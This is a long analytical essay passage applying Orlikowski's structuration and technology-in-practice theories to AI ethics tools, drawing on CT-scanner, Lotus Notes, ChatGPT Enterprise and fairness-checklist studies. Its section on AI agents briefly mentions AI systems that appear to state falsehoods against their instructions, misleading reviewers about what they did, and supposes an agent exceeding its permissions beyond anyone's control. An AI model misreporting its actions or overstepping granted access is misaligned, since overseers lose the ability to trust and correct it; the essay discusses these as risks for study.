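A model based on a misreading of Giddens can still describe organisations correctly, so his authority doesn't settle whether the model is right. The disagreement about Beta's clients is more important because evidence could help settle it, though Orlikowski reported no study of those clients. If the clients' staff came to work like Beta's consultants even where managers set loose deadlines and punished nobody for bypassing the tools, that would support the 1992 wording, whereas if they kept working in their own way, that would support the revision.

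### Technology-in-practice

The revised theory separates an artefact from what people do with it. The artefact is a bundle of properties, some chosen by its designers and some added by users. When people use it repeatedly in much the same way, they create a structure of use, which Orlikowski called a technology-in-practice. This structure then guides how they use the artefact the next time. In her terms, users enact structures through use rather than appropriate structures already in the technology.

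Orlikowski's example was software for preparing American tax returns. Its designers built in the tax code, arithmetic and the layout of the official forms. In the weeks before the April deadline, people use it repeatedly to enter figures and calculate totals, and in doing so they enact a set of rules for reporting their income. They can't use it to invent a new form, but they could use it to print blank forms and fill them in by hand, or to learn about the tax code. For most of the year people don't open it, so there is no technology-in-practice, although the program is still on the computer.

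A technology-in-practice can be hard to change. People who work together pick up similar habits from training and one another, and they soon take these habits for granted. In an earlier study of factories, Orlikowski and a colleague, Marcie Tyre, found that people's first ways of using a new technology quickly became fixed and were then hard to change, even when they caused continuing problems. This happened because managers wanted higher output, technical support staff were unavailable, and users preferred predictability. An AI ethics team that introduces a review form in a hurry, planning to improve it later, should therefore expect people to keep using the hurried version.

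Orlikowski held that a technology's physical properties always limit how people can use it. Techniques and methodologies expressed in words usually leave the most room for different uses, software leaves less and hard-wired machines leave the least. People also have less freedom when an artefact is part of a larger system, so an air traffic controller has less freedom with her workstation than someone with a computer at home. By including methodologies, Orlikowski relaxed her 1992 definition, which covered only hardware and software. Under the broader definition, a set of AI principles can count as an artefact, and her ranking suggests that companies will differ more in how they use principles than in how they use a program that automatically blocks a release.

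Orlikowski grouped the results of use into three types. In inertia, people use a new technology so little that their work stays the same. In application, they use it to do their existing work better, which strengthens the existing order, whether cooperative or competitive. In change, they use it to work in a substantially different way. Application is easy to mistake for change. For example, if a competitive company buys a documentation tool and each team uses it to make its model look good, the company will have better records but more competition between teams.

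The revision also affects what an organisation should measure. Orlikowski argued that managers and researchers should judge a technology by the returns on its use, because spending on it does not show what people do with it. The number of teams with access to a fairness toolkit measures only the availability of the artefact. To learn about the technology-in-practice, a researcher would have to find out when teams run the toolkit, which results they discuss, and whether they ever change a model because of those results.

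Most of the Beta study can be restated in the new terms. The screen formats were properties of the artefact and would have been the same in any firm. The rule that consultants must use them existed only in Beta's practice, where managers reprimanded people who broke it and consultants presented it to clients as a technical necessity. This description is better than the original because it shows what Beta could have changed without changing the software.

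### Sociomateriality

The practice approach can be criticised for leaning too far away from determinism. According to *Materiality and change*, researchers who criticise determinism often move to a view that is both more idealistic, stressing ideas over material things, and more voluntarist, stressing free choice. But whether ideas or material things matter more is a separate question from whether people have choices. The Marxist writer Harry Braverman thought that a managerial ideology made deskilling inevitable, which is a determinist view based on ideas. Most ergonomists care about the physical design of equipment and still believe that people have choices. A researcher can therefore take the details of a fairness toolkit seriously without assuming that they determine what a company will do.

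Orlikowski came to think that she had not dealt adequately with materiality. While studying virtual worlds in the early 2000s, she found that her existing theories, including structuration, were not working. She turned to the work of Karen Barad, Lucy Suchman and Annemarie Mol, and began to see people and material things as inseparable rather than as separate entities that interact. In *Sociomaterial Practices*, Orlikowski (2007) called this the "constitutive entanglement" of the social and the material. She argued that each is part of what the other is, so neither exists first and then affects the other.

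Orlikowski thought that her colleagues had barely begun to consider technology's role in organisations. In *The entanglement of technology and work in organizations*, Orlikowski and Scott (2008) examined four leading management journals and found that over 95% of the articles took no account of it. One of their examples of sociomateriality was web search. A search engine ranks pages partly by the links that people have put on other pages, and people write pages and links with the ranking in mind, so it is hard to say where the technology stops and its use begins.

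The same is true of many AI systems. A language model's answers depend on text that millions of people wrote, the judgements of people who rated its earlier answers, and the question it is asked. In the 2025 interview, Orlikowski said that AI, machine learning and large language models would continue to cause difficulties for researchers who study practices, because algorithms and data now affect what people do without anyone seeing them at work. A researcher at the release meeting can watch the chair glance at the clock, but can't watch a model rank job applicants.

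However, sociomateriality has a problem that resembles the one Archer found in Giddens. If the social and the material are inseparable, a researcher can't ask how much each contributed to a result. Holding people to account also requires some separation, since a forum needs to know what the software made impossible and what a manager merely discouraged. This distinction is quite clear in the case of the screens at Beta.

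A researcher can use part of this position without accepting all of it. Feldman and Orlikowski (2011), in *Theorizing Practice and Practicing Theory*, distinguished an empirical approach to practice from theoretical and philosophical ones. An empirical researcher can study what people do with an AI ethics tool without deciding whether people and tools are ultimately separate things. The 2000 version is the most useful of the three for this purpose, because it keeps the artefact distinct from its use. A researcher can then give several organisations the same artefact, or find several that already have it, and compare their practices.

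## Whether a technology can change practice by itself

Orlikowski's 1992 and 2000 theories disagree about whether a technology can contain structure, but both support the same argument about what happens when an organisation acquires one:

1. A technology affects practice only through people's use of it.
2. Organisational conditions, such as incentives, authority, expertise and norms, shape that use.
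3. Introducing a technology does not by itself alter those conditions.
4. Therefore, a technology does not by itself determine practice.

A technology may well be necessary for a new practice, although by this argument it is not sufficient. Before hospitals had computed tomography (CT) scanners, no improvement in a radiology department's culture could have given its doctors the images these machines produce. But if the argument is right, someone who knew everything about the scanner and nothing about the hospital could not predict how people there would work.

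Evidence for Premise 1 is useful because buyers can easily overestimate how much people will use what they have, though it may seem obvious that a program nobody opens changes nobody's work. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) reports that more than 7,000 office workers with an AI assistant built into their software used it, on average, in only 41% of the weeks studied. Premise 2 is a claim about causes, so testing it requires comparing people who have much the same technology but work in different conditions.

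### CT scanners in two hospitals

Stephen Barley, an American sociologist of work, published the best-known comparison in 1986. He observed the radiology departments of two Massachusetts hospitals, which he called Suburban and Urban, before they began CT scanning and for nearly nine months afterwards. He followed the radiologists, who are doctors, and the technologists, who operate the machines, and sorted their exchanges into recurring types, or "scripts". *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (Black, Carlile and Repenning, 2004) recounts the study in detail.

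Suburban started with one radiologist and two technologists who already knew CT, and transferred two more technologists who didn't. At first the technologists explained what they were doing, and the radiologist confirmed it or told them what he preferred and often why. By the end of the third week they were beginning to solve problems together. In the fourth week, five radiologists with no CT experience began taking turns in the scanning area. The technologists now knew more about scanning than the radiologists in charge of them. They taught the radiologists discreetly, and some radiologists even asked them about pathology, which was supposed to be the radiologists' subject. The radiologists grew anxious and hostile, blamed the technologists for faults in the equipment, and eventually retreated to their office. After that the technologists made the routine decisions on their own.

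At Urban, only the doctors understood CT. The hospital recruited one experienced radiologist, assigned one of its own radiologists who had kept up with the research, and transferred eight technologists from other kinds of imaging, such as X-ray. The doctors usually gave orders without explaining them, sometimes contradicted their own orders, and often took over the controls. The technologists could see no method in the orders, so they kept asking what to do next. The doctors concluded that the technologists weren't trying to learn, and controlled them more tightly. After four weeks, the doctors tried staying away from the scanner so that the technologists would become more independent. The technologists came to their office to ask for instructions and got derisive answers, and two weeks later the doctors returned to the scanner. Each group's response to the other sustained an arrangement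 that suited neither, which is the kind of pattern Giddens described.

Barley concluded that similar scanners had led to different divisions of authority, with Suburban leaving more decisions to technologists than Urban did. Hunter (2010), in *Same technology, different outcome?*, disputed this after re-analysing the data with different statistical assumptions. Hunter transformed the figures for who made decisions, fitted a curve instead of Barley's straight line, and used fewer variables to separate the phases. On this analysis, the two departments did not decentralise at different rates or go through different numbers of phases. Hunter also recommended that researchers say in advance what would count as a different outcome.

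A conclusion based on two hospitals is weak if it depends on the choice between a line and a curve. But Barley's study also allows each hospital to be compared with itself over time, and Hunter's criticism weakens this comparison less. At Suburban, joint problem-solving broke down when inexperienced radiologists arrived. At Urban, technologists made few operating decisions until inexperienced radiologists began working there too and the hospital had transferred the four technologists whom the doctors considered weakest. In both cases the staff changed while the scanner stayed the same. The technologists had also had longer to learn by then, which might explain some of the change at Urban but can't explain why relations at Suburban got worse.

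Black and colleagues built a simulation from Barley's observations to find out how expertise might produce these patterns. In their model, a hospital benefits soonest from a scanner when doctors and technologists are similarly skilled at operating it. This is plausible, but a model based on observations of two hospitals can't confirm that it holds for others.

### Lotus Notes in two firms

Barley treated the scanner's physical form as fixed. Orlikowski accepted this for scanners but not for information technology, which users can often modify. In her 2000 article, she drew on her studies of Lotus Notes, a program that went on sale in 1989. It combined email with shared discussion databases and let users build their own applications. Its five designers believed in collaboration and decentralised control, and they worked that way when they used early versions of the program to develop it.

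The chief information officer of a large consulting firm, which Orlikowski calls Alpha, bought thousands of copies of Lotus Notes. He had noticed that consultants in different offices kept solving the same problems from scratch, and hoped they would use the software to share their solutions. Most consultants barely used it. Orlikowski shadowed half a dozen managers and partners after their training and found that they spent an average of two minutes a day on Notes, usually to check email.

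Some consultants doubted that the program was useful, and training in its mechanics did little to persuade them. Others didn't want to spend unbillable hours on it, because Alpha judged everyone below partner partly on how many they had. Many even told Orlikowski they would leave the time they spent with her off their records, though the firm had given them a code for it. Others feared that sharing what they knew would hurt their chances in a firm where people either won promotion or left. A smaller group did use Notes, mostly to send memos and files faster.

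Alpha's 40 or so technical staff had the same program but didn't bill clients or compete for partnership. They used it constantly to exchange solutions and troubleshooting tips. So did the 50 customer support specialists at Zeta, a software company, who recorded each customer's problem and how they solved it. Their database grew from about 4,000 entries in December 1992 to 35,000 two years later. By then, specialists said they could solve up to half of new problems just by searching it. They described their department as cooperative, and their managers changed how they judged performance to reward good records and the reuse of old solutions.

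Alpha and Zeta were not using quite the same technology, because Zeta had built its own call-tracking application inside Notes. Zeta also trained its specialists by having them take practice calls. Comparing the technical staff and consultants within Alpha avoids some of these problems, but the technical staff also knew far more about computers. The best evidence that incentives mattered is what the consultants said about them. People can be wrong about their own motives, but few would falsely admit that their colleagues hide information to get ahead.

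Notes may also have had some similar effects in different firms. Karsten compared Zeta with Eiger, a company that used Notes to manage software development across three continents. In both, people came to depend on one another more, and in new ways. Both firms had adopted Notes to coordinate work, so this shared purpose may explain the similarity as well as the software does. But a researcher who looks only for differences between organisations could miss the similarity.

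### AI tools in hospitals and offices

An influential early study of professionals using AI, *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022), also took place in radiology, in three departments of a large American hospital. One department diagnosed lung cancer, another diagnosed breast cancer, and the third estimated the age of patients' bones. In all three, the AI results often conflicted with the radiologist's first judgement and came without reasons, which made the radiologists less certain.

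Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly took the AI results into account. They compared the results with their own readings and tried to reconcile the two, which took a lot of time when they were already overworked. In the other departments, radiologists either ignored the AI results or accepted them without much thought. Lebovitz and colleagues called this unengaged "augmentation", in quotation marks because it added nothing to the doctors' expertise. An outsider could not have learned about these differences just from knowing that the hospital had AI in three departments.

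However, the three departments also had different diagnostic tasks, and questioning the AI was perhaps more worthwhile for lung cancer than for bone age. The study is therefore stronger evidence for premise 1, that a tool has its effect through use, than for the claim that organisational conditions explain how people use it. The study also describes tools from before 2022. Today's systems can often give reasons for their answers, though a doctor would still need time to check those reasons.

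In a much larger study of more recent systems, *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) examined ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to organisations. They used 17.4 million messages to compare use by different kinds of worker in 1,764 organisations, six months after each had adopted the product. For 973 of these organisations, software also sorted the messages by task.

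Organisations differed widely in how quickly they adopted the product, how broadly they used it and what they used it for. Marketing and communications staff sent more messages than executives, and people early in their careers sent many more than senior staff. The mix of tasks varied with industry, job and seniority. In organisations that already had the product by June 2025, the amount of text it generated had roughly quadrupled by March 2026. Some of that growth may have occurred because the product increasingly came with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, although Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT still accounted for most of the use.

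All five researchers worked for OpenAI as staff or paid contractors and had detailed records that outsiders couldn't get. Their results fit premise 2 but support only part of it. A lawyer and a marketer would probably use ChatGPT differently in any company, so the differences between jobs show that the division of labour matters but reveal little about culture or incentives. Message records can't show whether someone avoided ChatGPT because her manager disapproved or because she had no use for it.

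Organisational conditions don't explain everything either. *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (2025) paired software developers who often used generative AI tools with teammates who seldom did. Each pair shared a manager, policies and codebase, so these alone can't explain why one developer used the tools more. Skill also matters. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a study of eleven teams in one software organisation, cites a trial with 5,172 customer support agents in which AI's effect on productivity varied with their experience and skill. Premise 2, that organisations shape use, is compatible with these findings because it leaves room for personal differences. But a company that finds one team ignoring a tool shouldn't assume that the team's culture is the cause.

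### What the tool makes easy or impossible

Premise 3 is the weakest. A tool's material properties make some actions easy, others difficult and a few impossible, so a new tool can change working conditions before any manager changes a rule. Barley and Paul Leonardi, who studies technology and organisations, urged researchers to take these properties seriously in *Materiality and change*. They returned to the subject in *What's Under Construction Here?* (2010), a review of studies that treat technology as a product of social action.

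In a 1990 article, Barley had already proposed how the effect spreads. A new machine immediately changes parts of a person's job that don't involve other people, such as her tasks and the skills they need. Those changes then alter how she deals with colleagues, and eventually who works with whom across the organisation. He illustrated this by comparing older and computerised imaging devices in two radiology departments.

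The scanners at Suburban and Urban fit this account. A radiologist with years of experience in X-rays could know less about a CT scan than the technologist beside him. Nobody had decided to redistribute expertise, which is one of the conditions listed in premise 2. It happened because the machine worked differently from the old ones. In a similar case from Orlikowski's 1992 paper, a company adopts email to improve communication and unintentionally weakens status barriers between staff. More recently, *From Model Design to Organizational Design* described workers who, without being told to, began leaving an AI assistant to take minutes and track what people had agreed to do.

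So premise 3 is false as it stands. But the conclusion needs only the weaker premise that introducing a technology does not settle all the conditions that shape its use. The scanner reduced the value of some radiologists' knowledge, but it didn't determine whom each hospital hired or when inexperienced doctors would start. Notes let the specialists at Zeta see one another's unsolved problems, and they began to offer help before anyone asked, which had previously been impractical. Alpha's consultants had the same program but mostly didn't use it to share their knowledge.

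Orlikowski sometimes overstated how much choice users have. In 1992 she wrote that they can always decline to use a technology, at the risk of censure, and that such constraints come from the institution, not the artefact. That was true of the screens at Beta, which consultants could have made by hand. But if an expenses program has no field for an unusual claim and the company accepts claims in no other way, a sympathetic clerk can't pay it. The organisation made its choice earlier, when it bought the program and ruled out other ways to claim. Where a tool leaves users little choice, researchers will learn more about the organisation's influence from studying the purchase than from watching people use the tool.

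### AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Companies now use agents to send email, make purchases and do research. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its purchasing account and tells it to keep the office stocked within a monthly budget. Over a weekend, the agent compares prices, cancels an order with the usual stationer and places one with a cheaper firm. The company has changed its supplier although nobody there used the agent that weekend in any ordinary sense, which seems to contradict premise 1.

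Orlikowski's original wording could cover such a case. She wrote that a technology has no effect unless people manipulate it "directly or indirectly", and the purchasing manager did so indirectly by setting up the agent. But if any earlier human decision counts as use, premise 1 is true of every machine that anyone has switched on, and no evidence could count against it. The premise would also not explain why the company changed its supplier.

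It is more useful to ask when somebody could have acted differently, an option Orlikowski thought users always have. A manager using a spreadsheet has that option every time she enters a number, but with an AI agent she has it mainly when she decides what it may do, what job to give it, and whether somebody will check its work.

The manager could have restricted the agent's permissions by setting a spending limit or blocking it from cancelling orders. She could also have deployed it only to compare prices and left the orders to her staff. Organisational conditions influence both decisions, since a manager with too few staff has a reason to give the agent more freedom. But permissions and deployment determine only what the agent might do. They keep premise 1 true in the weak sense that people made the weekend's events possible.

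Review can preserve more of the premise because it puts a person between the agent's proposal and its effect. For this to work, the reviewer has to see the proposal before it takes effect, have time to understand it, and be able to refuse it. A clerk who must approve 400 orders an hour will probably approve them all. Her approval would then be like the Thursday release meeting after its members stopped asking questions, and an auditor who saw her name on every order would overestimate how much she had decided.

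Review can still matter in research. In their first tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan found that expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). Until somebody accepts such a paper or acts on it, it has little effect on how other researchers work. The same team noted that AI has advanced rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify. Premise 1 is therefore most open to doubt for those tasks, because an organisation that can check results automatically has less reason to have a person check them.

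Review also depends on accurate information, and an agent may supply much of it. Prospect quoted the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describing AI systems that appeared to state things they knew to be false, against their instructions. How far a system can "know" anything is disputed, but either way, a reviewer who relies on the agent's own summary of what it did could be misled.

Premise 1 needs amending to cover these cases. A better version would be that a technology affects practice either through people's use of it or through actions it takes under arrangements that people made and could change. Premise 2 then has to cover those arrangements as well as everyday use. With these changes, the conclusion still holds. For example, two companies could buy the same agent and end up with different purchasing practices because only one lets it cancel orders.

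Because the amended premise includes the words "could change", it would not hold for what an agent did after exceeding its permissions if nobody could stop it. The company's structure and culture might explain how the agent got out of control if, for instance, nobody had time to test the limits on its access, but they would explain much less of what it did afterwards.

### Whether capability can outrun organisations

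As with the weekend purchases, an agent can also change what a company does before anyone there has formed a habit of using it, whereas Alpha's consultants could ignore Notes for years.

Kapoor and colleagues consider AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They nevertheless expect human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, to set the pace at which AI transforms society. Their example is medicine, where AI may find new drugs faster but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They think analysts should start with such bottlenecks and then ask whether computer simulations could do some of the testing or regulators could work differently.

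Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of the case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but were still "normal" technologies. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens replies that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and urges them to face how different AI may be. That may explain some of the essay's appeal, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

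Kapoor and colleagues use the term "technological determinism" for the opposing view, that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will remove the bottlenecks. Many heads of AI companies expect something like this when they predict a century's progress in a few years. Some of the industry's strongest critics expect it too, and so concentrate on slowing the growth of capabilities. People who hold this view think premise 2 will stop being true once AI is capable enough, because organisational conditions will no longer have much influence on the result.

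AI could also change practice in a less dramatic way, if new organisations replaced existing ones. Chatterji and colleagues cite research showing that startups built around AI are smaller and flatter than comparable firms and employ a larger share of engineers. If such startups took customers from established companies, an industry's practice could change quickly even if the established companies didn't change. Anyone who estimated the pace of change from how slowly large firms adapt could then underestimate it. This wouldn't refute premise 2, since the startups would also use AI in ways that suited their own structure.

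Past experience favours the view of Kapoor and colleagues. *The Truth Is Not Out There*, an essay about predictions of a "digital economy", cites decades of research in which organisations struggled to carry out technological change and faced unintended consequences. But most of that research concerned tools that did nothing until somebody used them, so it is weaker evidence about agents. The data on ChatGPT Enterprise fit both views so far. Organisations were still learning how to fit the product into their work, yet many increased their use of it several-fold within a year.

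Harms may also arrive faster than benefits. Speeding up drug trials requires regulators, hospitals and drug companies to change together, but an AI agent could leak patients' records after just one hospital gives it access to the wrong database. Even if Kapoor and colleagues are right about the pace of AI's effects on society as a whole, an ethics team can't count on slow organisational change to give it time.

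### The word "determinant"

In Orlikowski's theory, neither technology nor the organisation determines practice in the strict sense of fixing the outcome, because the four influences she describes run in both directions. Structure and culture are still determinants of AI ethics work in the looser sense used in many fields, where a determinant is any factor that helps to explain an outcome, as when researchers call income a determinant of health.

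At Zeta, for example, a cooperative culture made specialists willing to record their solutions in Notes. The records gave the department a new way of cooperating, because specialists could see where colleagues were stuck and offer help without being asked. Managers also judged performance partly by the quality of the records. A researcher who arrived in 1994 and measured only the culture and the number of records might have concluded that the culture had produced the records, and missed the records' contribution to the culture.

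## What happens to ethics tools when organisations use them

At Zeta, a cooperative culture and a shared database strengthened each other. An ethics tool can also strengthen the habits of the organisation that adopts it, including bad ones.

Suppose two companies, Ash and Birch, sell software that ranks job applicants, and both adopt the fairness checklist that Microsoft published in 2020. Madaio, Stark and colleagues warn in *AI Fairness Checklist* that a team that considers each demographic group separately may miss harm to people who belong to several. So both companies test combinations of groups and find that their software ranks women over fifty below equally qualified men and younger women. Under the checklist, each team should then revise the system or, if it can't, document why and consider abandoning development.

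Ash and Birch can both say that they followed the checklist, but they handle the failed item differently. Ash stops the release, and the team spends three weeks on a fix. At Birch, the product manager decides that no fix is possible before Friday's launch. He writes "known limitation, to be revisited", files the form and releases the software.

Orlikowski's four influences help explain how this happens. People at both companies finish designing the tool when they decide what to do with it. The checklist left the fairness criteria for each team to define. Ash made a signed checklist a condition of release, while Birch put a blank copy in every project folder.

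The checklist also affects what people do. Without it, perhaps neither team would have looked at older women, so even Birch has learned something. And it constrains Birch a little, because the product manager can't later claim that nobody knew.

Most of the difference comes from how the two organisations are set up. At Ash, a reviewer from outside the product team signs the form, and salespeople may not promise a date until she has. At Birch, the product manager fills in the form, approves it himself and earns a bonus for launching on time.

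Finally, each use of the tool either changes the company's habits or reinforces them. Ash's other teams hear about the three weeks and start testing earlier, because a late failure is expensive. At Birch, the next product manager copies the phrase "known limitation, to be revisited", since it caused no trouble last time. After ten launches, precedent makes it as hard to object as it was at the Thursday release meeting. Birch's board sees a completed checklist for every project, so if it judged the programme by the number of completed forms, it would think Birch was doing as well as Ash.

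Either pattern could change. A failure delays Ash's teams by weeks, so they have a reason to choose criteria that their models will easily pass. If a court ordered Birch to disclose its files, they could embarrass the company, and its managers might then take the forms more seriously or just write less down.

### The checklist studies

Some real teams have moved from Birch's practice towards Ash's. For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) interviewed a practitioner whose company had introduced checks on whether disabled people could use its products. The practitioner said that teams released products with problems for a while, but now "they definitely block shipping". This is one person's recollection, and it doesn't establish what caused the change. But many other participants thought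 a fairness checklist would work only if leaders made fairness a priority, as they had with accessibility, security and privacy.

The study produced the checklist that Ash and Birch use. It involved 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, who worked on 37 products, services or consulting projects. While conducting 14 interviews, the researchers drafted a checklist from existing ones and earlier research. The draft covered six stages, from the first idea for a system to monitoring it after launch. They then revised it over 27 workshops in which practitioners suggested changes and marked the items that would be easy or hard for them.

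At the time, fairness work mostly depended on individuals who happened to notice a problem and were willing to mention it. One described having to be an "annoying squeaky wheel", because development had no set stage for raising concerns. Another wanted everyone to have a "big red button" they could press without becoming known as a troublemaker. They hoped a checklist would make raising a concern an ordinary part of the job. There is some precedent in surgery, where nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns, and surgeons were more likely to listen, after hospitals introduced checklists.

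Practitioners also worried that teams would game the checklist. One said that teams could reach a numerical target without making anything fairer. So the researchers left out numerical thresholds and used words like "scrutinize", which they hoped would start a discussion. They compared this to checklists in structural engineering, which are meant to ensure that the right people have met and talked about risks. But without a threshold it is harder to say that an item has failed, and a manager like Birch's can take advantage of that.

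Madaio and colleagues drew a warning from aviation. After several airline crashes in the 1980s, researchers studied how pilots used their checklists. Manufacturers had written many of the checklists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. Pilots skipped items that seemed redundant, or ran several together, and so missed critical actions. The researchers called the checklists only the "outer shell" of the problem.

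The 2020 study collected practitioners' views on what a checklist might do for them, and left trials with working teams for later. It is therefore good evidence of what they wanted and feared, but not of whether the checklist changed any decisions.

Four years later, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, gave the same checklist to 13 practitioners from seven organisations, three of whom had already used it. They asked each person to adapt it to a real project while thinking aloud, and to sketch how their team would do this. Adapting it was a separate task, which employers seldom recognised as AI ethics work. Somebody had to remove irrelevant items, add legal requirements, turn broad questions into tasks and assign them. One participant loved a question about whom a system would give power to or take power from, but expected colleagues to ask, "Well,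 what do I do about that?"

Teams that discussed the checklist together developed a shared vocabulary. A manager of data scientists in healthcare said the team could refer back to its first meeting when somebody later asked why a model included race or gender. A company that hired a consultant to adapt the checklist would save staff time but might lose this benefit.

Teams can also reuse a form too readily. The 2024 study cites a team that documented a dataset with a template called a Data Card, then adapted the completed card for a second dataset it believed was similar. The first card lacked sections that turned out to be crucial for the second dataset, and the team left them out again.

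Participants mostly expected product or project managers to adapt the checklist, but they didn't know who would judge whether an item was complete or make the final "go" or "no-go" decision. One participant wanted an adviser with enough authority to approve the work. Another feared that if a compliance officer required the checklist, people would treat it as "busywork".

These two wishes can be compatible, depending on what the officer checks. If she checks only that the form exists, people will probably fill it in as quickly as they can. If she can question the answers and delay a release when they are poor, she is a forum in Bovens's sense, and the team has a reason to think about what it writes.

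Later research suggests that practice has improved unevenly. Deng and colleagues found that fairness testing has become a habit for some developers, though their review also reports concern that documentation may become a compliance exercise. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), based on interviews with 26 people on several continents, found that fairness checks were still inconsistent and often relied on proxies or improvised tests. Six of the 26 treated fairness as negotiable and four as a core value. Only five considered it at least as important as delivering features. The sample is too small to measure how common these attitudes are, but it suggests that Birch's manager would not be unusual.

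### What toolkits assume about their users

Many ethics toolkits, which are collections of software, guides or exercises, leave managers out, although a checklist can include an item for them. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023) studied 27 toolkits. They selected these from 57 they found in 2021, choosing a varied set that practitioners seemed to be using. Technology companies had helped to produce 16 of them. The researchers read each toolkit's materials to find out who its designers expected to do ethics work, and how.

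The tools' designers mostly expected technical staff to test models. Many wrote that fairness depended on society as well as software, but their tools were mainly for data scientists and developers. They often recommended talking to people whom a system might harm, but gave little guidance on how to find these people, what to ask them or what to do if they objected to the whole project. In most cases, these people were expected to provide information but had no power over the design.

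The designers also assumed that users had authority. Deon, a program that generates ethics checklists, was meant for developers who "have influence over how data science gets done". The design firm IDEO wrote in the instructions for a set of cards that every team member should feel empowered to raise a concern and pause the work. The rule is good, but the cards can't protect a junior designer whose manager is annoyed by the pause. Only one of the 27 toolkits, Design Ethically, included resources for workplace organising, through which employees with little individual authority might gain some together.

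Some assumptions are harder to see because they are technical. Audit-AI, a program that looks for discriminatory patterns in data and predictions, takes its statistical tests from American guidelines on hiring. A bank in another country could run it on loan applications and get an official-looking result without knowing that the tests were designed for hiring in the US.

Toolkit designers also gave different reasons for doing ethics work, with some citing harm to people and others citing legal, financial or reputational risks to the company. An ethics team may get funding more easily by talking about these risks, because companies already have departments that manage them. But those departments may overlook people who are unlikely to sue or attract publicity, even if an AI system harms them badly.

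Wong and colleagues examined what designers had written, so their study can't show how teams used the toolkits. In Orlikowski's revised theory, the assumptions are properties of the artefact, and a team could ignore them. For example, a data scientist could run a toolkit meant for solitary use in front of her whole department, if she knew she could and her colleagues were willing to come.

Research suggests that many practitioners had trouble even with the technical part of assessing fairness. Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021) found that they struggled to choose performance measures, decide which groups to compare and collect the data they needed. Business pressures also led teams to put customers ahead of marginalised groups. Teams using a toolkit still have to decide which groups to prioritise, so a company could measure fairness carefully in its most profitable market and never examine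 the people its system harms most.

The fairness checklist starts with envisioning a system and defining its data, which assumes that one team builds everything. That assumption has become less realistic since 2020, because many teams now build products on large models that another company has trained. Madaio and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that such a team may not be able to start at the top of the list and may not know what data the other company used. The team can still test the finished product, but it can't account for decisions it had no part in.

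### A platform in a telecommunications company

Some companies try to govern AI through the software their teams use to build it. Beta did something similar when it turned its methodology into programming tools, but these companies' rules cover ethics as well as efficiency.

*Striving for Responsible AI* (Thuis and Levina, 2025) is a three-year study of how a European telecommunications company governed AI in its daily work. The company created new roles, such as a governance officer, and new bodies, such as an ethical council. It also saw its AI development platform as a key part of governing AI.

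Staff often didn't use the platform as the company intended, and frequently relied on simpler "shadow tools" for governance work. They set and enforced the rules largely by talking in frequent model review meetings and community workshops, and by regulating themselves with standards. This taught them what the company's values meant for their own work, which helped close the gap between its ambitious policy and their daily practice.

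Thuis and Levina concluded that discussion helped the company overcome the limits of bureaucratic controls. A platform can require people to fill in a field, for example, but they may still have to discuss what a good entry would be. The simplicity of the shadow tools suggests that convenience mattered too. Staff used these tools to do governance work, so their avoidance of the platform doesn't show that they wanted to avoid scrutiny. Birch's official records make it look more careful than it is, whereas records of platform use at the telecommunications company would, on their own, have left out much of the care that people took.

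However, an auditor or new manager who doesn't know about a shadow tool can't check what is in it, and knowledge can be lost when the person who maintains it leaves. A company that discovers shadow tools should probably find out what makes them useful before banning them.

The study covered one company and did not compare it with a similar firm that had the platform but held no review meetings. It therefore supports the claim that people governed AI through discussion, but doesn't show how much the discussion improved the AI systems. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *PhD defence T.A.T. (Tamara) Thuis* (2026) describes a doctoral thesis that also draws on more than three years of research inside a large organisation. According to this description, the thesis argues that responsibility for AI shifts as people, algorithms, tools and processes change. If so, a form that names the person responsible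 for a system will go out of date unless somebody keeps revising it.

### Whether better tools would solve the problem

A toolkit designer could reply that most of these problems come from badly designed software rather than from the organisation. On this view, a company whose staff prefer simpler tools should build a simpler platform, and a toolkit should explain its metrics better if data scientists can't choose between them.

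In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), researchers watched practitioners think aloud as they learned and used toolkits, and checked the results with a survey. They found several ways better design could help users adapt the tools to their own situation, work with other people and explain results to them. Deng and colleagues likewise found that tools still suit daily work poorly. Madaio and colleagues noted in 2020 that people in surgery used checklists more, and with better results, when those affected had helped to design and introduce them.

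Designers can fit a tool into the existing workflow. The 2020 study looked for points where teams already paused, so that the checklist wouldn't require an extra meeting. One practitioner in the 2024 study preferred to add fairness questions to the privacy review because colleagues were tired of reviews. This saves effort, but the privacy reviewers may then treat fairness as a part of privacy.

Designers can also explain what a metric means and when it is misleading. A product manager who sees only "disparity: 0.08" can't tell whether the disparity is serious. She could decide better if she saw how many more qualified older women the software would reject than men with the same experience. Designers can also involve the people who will use a tool or be affected by its results. Wong and colleagues recommended that toolkits support non-technical work, help users talk to people without technical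 backgrounds, and treat ethics as a problem for collective action. For example, a toolkit could help staff ask their leaders for more time.

But a toolkit can't make the leaders agree. "I get paid to go fast," one practitioner said in the 2020 study. Another said that overloaded teams first drop whatever isn't part of an official process. A quicker tool would shorten fairness work, and a language model can now draft answers to a whole checklist in minutes. At Ash, the draft might leave people more time to discuss the difficult items. At Birch, the product manager would file it unread, and the team would lose the discussion that was the checklist's main purpose.

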